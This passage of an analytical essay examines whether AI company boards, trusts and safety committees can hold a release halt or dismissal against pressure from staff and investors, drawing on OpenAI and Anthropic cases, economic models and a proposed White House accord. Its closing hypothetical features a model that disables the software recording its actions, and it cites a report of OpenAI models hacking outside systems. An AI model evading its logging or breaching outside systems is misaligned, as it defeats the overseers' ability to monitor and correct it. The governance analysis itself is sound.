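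A formal vote might turn out differently from a public letter if employees could vote in secret. Anthropic's staff may also care more about the trust than OpenAI's staff cared about their board. But the override gives Anthropic employees who oppose a dismissal a way to help reverse it without threatening to leave, which OpenAI's employees did not have.

### Careful guardians or powerless ones?

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of the override clause, but according to Fortune, they do not think it solves the conflict between mission and profit. Guardians who know that a large majority can overrule them have to be more careful. They will want good evidence, a prepared explanation and allies before they act. OpenAI's directors did not have enough of any of these in 2023.

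An override could also limit the damage to the company, because opponents could reverse a board's decision by voting instead of by wrecking the company.

The objection is that nearly everyone may be wrong about a danger. The trust exists for the case in which staff, founders and investors all want to release a model that they should not. The 85 per cent majority needed to overrule the trustees is normally hard to reach, but it is easiest to reach when the pressure is greatest. Employees who vote to overrule them also risk almost nothing, unlike those who threaten to resign.

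The clause can also deter guardians from acting even if nobody uses it. In the earlier worked example, acting was worthwhile only if the decision had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting. Suppose a dismissal would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting without the clause, and the clause would let opponents reverse one in three of the dismissals that would otherwise have lasted. The chance would fall to 33 per cent, so the guardians would do better not to act, and outsiders would see only an inactive trust and an unused clause.

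Guardians can lose their power even when no one has the right to override them, as happened to OpenAI's board and Ben & Jerry's independent directors. An override therefore takes away some power that guardians might have lost anyway.

Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger for the clause as it was before the offering. They wanted guardians to answer to investors, who have money at stake and do not run the company. If founders and employees now hold the override, the trust answers to the people it is supposed to watch. Founders and employees may well be more committed to safety than investors are, and the founders created the trust. But they are the least neutral judges of whether to dismiss a founder. The new arrangement probably also makes it harder to sustain a halt that the founders dislike, and easier to defend one they support against impatient investors.

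### What the dropped pause commitment changed

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training. Its board can still order a pause, but directors who want one can no longer cite that commitment and have to argue for the pause on their own judgement.

Anthropic's share prospectus supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also concludes that the business plan depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Investors have now bought shares on that basis.

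A long halt would be expensive. Zinner reports that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.4 billion a week. Revenue in the third quarter was about $1.3 billion a week. Several of the suppliers who will receive this money also own shares in Anthropic. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner rightly adds that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

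Anthropic could still afford to delay one model. It had $131 billion in hand before the offering, according to Mowshowitz, and the offering and a private sale of shares brought in about $117 billion more after costs. Its existing models would also keep earning money. Fear of falling behind competitors probably deters a delay of a few months more than the cost does.

### Which powers anyone has used

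Google, Meta and xAI have no comparable body charged with protecting a mission, and their boards would find it hard to defy founders or owners who have enough votes to replace the directors. Nearly all the evidence on how powers to remove a chief executive or halt development work at a leading AI company therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Power | Known use since 2023 | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
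| OpenAI's committee can delay or halt a release | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays while it waited for information | None, according to Kolter |
| OpenAI's board can dismiss the chief executive | None | |
| OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors | Appointments | None known |
| Anthropic's trust can elect and remove four directors | Appointments | None known |
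| Anthropic's board can halt a model or dismiss the chief executive | None known | |
| Stockholders can overrule Anthropic's trust | None known | |

The table leaves out OpenAI's pause over Astra, because management appears to have made that decision itself, and Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026, because the company was obeying a government order.

Nobody is known to have used any of these powers against strong opposition since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023. There may have been no occasion to. That explanation is less plausible for OpenAI after the summer of 2026, because a committee that knew what the staff had seen by early July would have had a strong case for a halt, even before it learned about Hugging Face.

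OpenAI's committee is still in a better position to stop a release than Anthropic's trust. The committee can act directly, under a duty that excludes profit, and two attorneys general can hold the company to the arrangement. The trust has to act through directors who must balance the mission against stockholders' interests. The two bodies are closer in their ability to remove a chief executive. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they appoint, so they could replace directors who refused to act without removing themselves, as most of OpenAI's foundation directors would have to. But Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule the trustees, and Altman has no such right at OpenAI.

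## Measures meant to make the power hold

A company can do much before a crisis to help its board act and keep to its decision, and governments can do more. Most of these measures target either premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that opponents can make it painful to hold firm, or premise 3, that directors tend to give way under that pressure. If people see a measure work, it also weakens premise 4, that the chief executive expects the board to back down. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on a board under attack, so most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, other industries and economic theory.

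### Ballots, chairs and critics

The easiest measure is a secret first ballot. Before any discussion, each director writes down whether to act, and someone reads out the count without the names. This helps with premise 3 while directors are still hiding their doubts from one another. If four of six directors want to dismiss the chief executive but each is waiting for another to go first, they learn from the count that they have a majority. Writing down a view also seems to strengthen people's resolve, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

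In *Information Escrows* (2012), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed that an intermediary hold a complaint and forward it only if enough other people make the same one. They had other settings in mind, but a board could use this stronger measure by having its outside lawyer report the result of a ballot only if a majority wanted to act. In the earlier example based on Warther's model, a director had to be 80 per cent sure of support because a failed attempt would do the director so much harm. If nobody hears about failed attempts, they do almost no harm, and the director can vote for change even when support is unlikely.

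On a board of six, people can often guess who voted which way in a secret ballot. The ballot also protects directors only until they have to take the formal vote and defend it, so it does little to help them withstand a revolt that starts afterwards.

An independent chair, who is not an executive, can put a dismissal or a halt on the agenda without the chief executive's help. OpenAI's chair in 2023 was its president, Greg Brockman, so the four directors had to organise without his knowledge. The general evidence for independent chairs is weak. Dan Dalton and colleagues combined earlier studies in 1998 and found almost no link between separating the posts of chair and chief executive and financial performance, though financial performance is as poor a test here as it is for independent directors. An independent chair can also misuse the agenda. At the University of Virginia, Helen Dragas collected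 votes one at a time and skipped the debate that might have exposed the plan's weaknesses.

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the favoured proposal. A director assigned this role risks less by objecting, which should help with premise 3. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

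Sincere critics seem to work better than assigned ones. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues compared a person who really disagreed with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. People produced more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the assigned critics. In a related experiment, Nemeth's group found that an assigned critic could even prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may treat an assigned critic's objections as a performance and feel that they have dealt with them by listening politely.

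These were short laboratory discussions, so the difference may be smaller on a board that has worked together for years. An assigned critic could still have helped OpenAI's directors by asking whether anyone had checked Ilya Sutskever's memo. But someone who is only playing a part has no conviction to help them resist the pressure of a staff revolt.

A board therefore needs at least two people with real doubts, because one ally makes it much easier to hold out against a group. Zico Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's foundation who did not also sit on the company's board until the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, as Stokel-Walker reports. His appointment gives Kolter a possible ally, though Asch's results suggest that the benefit disappears if an ally changes sides.

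### Directors who care more about safety than most

A company could also pick directors who give safety more weight than its staff and investors do. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made a similar case for central bankers in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation because it briefly raises employment. People expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Rogoff's remedy was a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People expect this banker to resist the temptation, so they raise wages and prices less, and inflation is lower.

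The drawback is that economies also suffer shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and a banker who cares too much about inflation will fight it at the expense of jobs. Let *w* be the weight the banker puts on inflation, where 1 is the public's own weight. In a simplified version of the model, the public's loss, apart from a constant, is

1/*w*² + 4(1 + *w*²)/(1 + *w*)².

The first term is the harm from expected inflation, and the second is the harm from shocks. The 4 reflects the size of the shocks.

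| Banker's weight on inflation (*w*) | Loss from expected inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.22 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 3.34 | 3.35 |

With these numbers, the public does best with a banker who cares about inflation roughly twice as much as the public does. A banker who cares ten times as much is worse than one who shares the public's view. Rogoff showed that, in general, the best banker dislikes inflation more than the public does, but not infinitely more.

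Staff and investors who never expect a halt will make plans that a halt would wreck. A more cautious board could change what they plan for, but it would also halt some harmless models. If the comparison holds, a company should look for directors who are somewhat more cautious than the people around them, but much less cautious than the most worried people it can find.

The evidence from central banking is encouraging but disputed. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Adam Posen replied that a strong financial industry opposed to inflation might explain both the independence and the low inflation. If Posen is right, central bankers kept inflation low partly because influential people wanted them to, and a cautious director at an AI company would need similar backing.

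Predicting who will resist pressure is also hard. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's trust is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the company's founders helped choose the first trustees. Directors can also change after they join a board. Ellen Aprill, another law professor, said of the people who sit on both of OpenAI's boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

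### Preparing before a crisis

A trigger written in advance, such as a test result that stops a release, works against premise 3 by putting the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The American rule for failing banks shifts the burden in the same way. A trigger is little use if managers can waive it or the board rewrites it as soon as a model reaches it.

OpenAI's directors had reasons for dismissing Altman but nothing ready to publish. A board could keep a short file of its concerns, with evidence it has checked, written so that it can be published without exposing its sources. This mainly addresses premise 2, since some people join a revolt because they have heard only one side. Publishing the file would also let outsiders judge whether a later reversal answers the original charges. Market Basket's board made specific accusations in 2025 and won, but it had the majority owners'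 support. Mira Murati heard the OpenAI directors' reasons and still signed the letter against them. Publishing can also bring a libel suit or reveal a model's weaknesses to criminals, so lawyers will often advise a board to say less.

A company's lawyers and safety staff normally report to its chief executive. A board with its own lawyers and safety staff can test evidence without alerting the person it is investigating. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, management in effect decided 72 per cent of the time because the board knew the facts one time in five. If the board's own staff raised that to one time in two, the figure would fall to 45 per cent. Better information makes directors less likely to give in because they are unsure, but it does not stop engineers from leaving. The board's staff may hope for jobs at the company later, which would give them a reason to keep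 quiet.

A board that dismisses a chief executive needs a successor who has heard the reasons and agreed to defend them. OpenAI's board appointed Murati without that agreement. Its opponents were better prepared. Fan and Nguyen recount that the staff's letter proposed two new directors by name, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, and Taylor became chairman. A ready successor makes collapse less likely and so weakens premise 2. But news of the search may leak, the best internal candidates are often loyal to the person they would replace, and Market Basket's board lost in 2014 even with two successors in place.

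Boards can also rehearse, with people playing angry staff, a large investor and the press. In October 2014, American and British officials similarly practised handling the failure of a large international bank. An exercise might have shown Sutskever that the staff would care who ran the company. The nearest measured evidence comes from debriefs, in which people review how an exercise or a task went. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples in 2013 and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average. That is a good reason to expect fewer blunders, but directors lose nothing in a rehearsal, so a rehearsal can't show whether they would hold firm in a real crisis.

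A short delay with a fixed end may be enough. If a board has a 95 per cent chance of maintaining a halt through any one week, it has an 81 per cent chance of completing a four-week delay, compared with 54 per cent for twelve weeks. A fixed delay also ends without anyone having to back down, so opponents have less reason to fight it. In November 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article that cites Reuters.

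Investors therefore do not always punish a delay. But they learned about this one along with other news, the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, and the chief executive had announced it himself. Investors might have reacted very differently to a delay that he opposed. Opponents can also wait for a short delay to end, and if the danger remains, the board has to start again with less goodwill.

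The last of these preparations protects employees' pay with a promise to buy some of their shares at the pre-halt price. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares, and a halt would cut their price by a fifth. The engineer would lose $400,000 without the promise, or $200,000 if the company had promised to buy half of the shares. For 5,000 such engineers, the company would pay $5 billion for shares now worth $4 billion, a net cost of $1 billion.

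This weakens premise 2 by giving staff less reason to revolt. The evidence is indirect. In 2023, OpenAI's staff stood to lose a share sale, which gave them a strong reason to want Altman back. But money would not have removed their loyalty to him. The company might also be short of cash during a long halt, and staff who expected the shares to fall anyway would have a reason to welcome a halt.

### The White House accord

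Outside authorities can protect a board from opponents who want to abolish or ignore it, which weakens premise 2. For example, investors who wanted to get rid of OpenAI's safety committee would also have to persuade California's attorney general. But the attorney general is an elected official and may give in to the same pressure.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor to check it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

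The companies later agreed on deadlines, but none for the auditors to complete any work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have held a committee meeting to review compliance by the same date.

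The fourth layer could be the most useful because it would give directors information that had not passed through the chief executive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives could also dismiss warnings from an internal team that reports only to them. However, none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives the committee power to halt a model.

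Another weakness is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a plant normally hired the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. An auditor of AI models has no comparable legal limit to check against, so it is probably easier to please the client.

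The accord is voluntary. Basu reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. A legal requirement would stop a company from abolishing the committee after a dispute, but members could still be too frightened or too badly informed to use its power.

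### An order that binds every company

Amodei wants a law that lets the government block risky training or releases, because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and government control over the pace of development. The limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

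An order to everyone removes the fear that a halt will simply hand the lead to a competitor. Suppose a board values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival continues | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|
| **Company continues** | 0 | 5 |
| **Company halts** | −4 | 3 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by continuing. It gets 0 rather than −4 if the rival continues, and 5 rather than 3 if the rival halts. If the rival reasons the same way, both continue and get 0, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by halting together. An order that binds both companies leaves only these two outcomes, so halting becomes the better choice. A penalty of more than 4 for continuing also makes halting a company's best choice, even if the rival continues.

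The order also weakens the staff's threat to leave, because a company that hired them, as Microsoft offered to in 2023, would have to halt the work too. And directors would find it easier to resist pressure because they could truthfully say the decision was not theirs.

The critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the large companies that help write them. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while firms that make many small, specialised models cannot. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those people can download and modify. A law could exempt the cheapest models, which would answer much of Sacks's objection but leave some of the risks from smaller models unregulated.

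In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's earlier essay from September. He agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This is a good argument against letting Amodei set the pace, and arguably an argument for the legal power Amodei now proposes.

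Others find the plan too weak. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for harm, but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

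Amodei still thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An American order would not bind companies in China, so some of the fear of losing a lead would remain. Officials can also yield to pressure. Regulators tend to put off closing banks when an election is near, and politicians who could halt a model might want its economic benefits. By early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

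### The case against too much firmness

Making a board immune to pressure also prevents others from correcting its mistakes. Suppose a board orders 100 halts, 70 justified and 30 mistaken. The table compares three ways of responding to opposition.

| How the board responds | Justified halts that last | Mistaken halts that last |
|---|---|---|
| Never reverses | 70 | 30 |
| Gives way to pressure 80 per cent of the time, right or wrong | 14 | 6 |
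| Reverses 80 per cent of its mistakes and 10 per cent of its justified halts | 63 | 6 |

If a lasting mistake does as much harm as a justified halt does good, the net benefit is 40 for the unmovable board, 8 for the weak one and 57 for the one that learns. If a mistake does two and a half times as much harm, perhaps because it delays important medical research, the unmovable and weak boards both do slightly more harm than good, and the unmovable board does worse than the weak one. The board that learns still does much more good than harm.

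Several of the measures make it harder for a board to recognize and correct its mistakes. Directors who have published their reasons will be embarrassed to withdraw them. People chosen for their caution may dismiss good evidence that a model is safe, and two allies can reinforce each other's errors as easily as they give each other courage. It would help to get a second opinion from someone who had no part in the original decision, and to state beforehand what evidence would justify lifting a halt.

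Directors who answer to nobody may also use their power badly. They could halt a model to win a quarrel with the chief executive, or pursue a cause that has little to do with safety. Fried and Reiter think unaccountable guardians hurt both investors and the mission at OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's. If Sutskever's account is right, most of OpenAI's directors were open to merging with a competitor rather than taking Altman back, and the staff had no formal way to challenge them.

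It is difficult to make the board answerable to someone who does not profit from the release, since stockholders and employees with shares usually do. A court or regulator is more neutral, but slower and possibly less well informed. A halt could expire after a few weeks unless the board renews it, with an outside panel reviewing the evidence each time. This would limit the damage from a bad decision without letting social pressure overturn a good one within days.

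### A release that staff and investors want

Suppose a company plans to release its next model on a Tuesday. The model has passed the company's own safety tests, but on the Thursday before, an outside tester finds that it sometimes disables the software that records its actions. The chief executive's safety staff think they can fix this after the release. Employees are due to sell shares the following week at a price based on the launch succeeding, and a rival will probably release a similar model within a month.

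A committee of five can stop the release. Two members are worried, two are unsure, and the chair, a friend of the chief executive, wants to go ahead. If nobody has prepared, the finding may reach them as one line in a long report. If they do discuss it, the chair speaks first, the two unsure members agree, and the worried members lose three to two.

An auditor who reports directly to the committee would at least get the finding to all five members before the weekend. A secret first ballot would then show that only one of them clearly favours release. That result might be enough to secure a four-week delay, since the unsure members could support more testing without calling the model dangerous. A written trigger would help even more, because if the company had agreed months earlier that tampering with such records stops a release, the chief executive would have to argue for an exception.

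The staff would learn about the delay on Monday. A published explanation might persuade some of them, and a guaranteed share price would calm others. Neither measure would restrain the rival. If the rival released its model in the third week, the committee would find it very hard to renew the delay unless the same order applied to both companies.

Rough numbers show how the measures combine. These are assumptions, not estimates from any real company.

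| Measures in place | Committee learns in time | Votes to delay | Delay lasts | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| Direct reports from an auditor | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |
| First ballot and written trigger | 60% | 70% | 50% | 21% |
| Published reasons and guaranteed share price | 60% | 40% | 65% | 16% |
| All of these | 90% | 70% | 65% | 41% |
| All of these, and an order that binds rivals | 90% | 70% | 85% | 54% |

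No single set of measures raises the chance above 21 per cent, because the power can still fail at the other two stages. A successor would make a difference here only if the chief executive released the model anyway, because the committee would then need the board to remove him or her.

The tester might also be wrong. If a second laboratory repeated the test in the first week and found that a fault in the testing software had switched off the records, the committee should lift the delay at once and publish the result. Doing so would correct a mistake, even though staff and investors had wanted the delay lifted all along.
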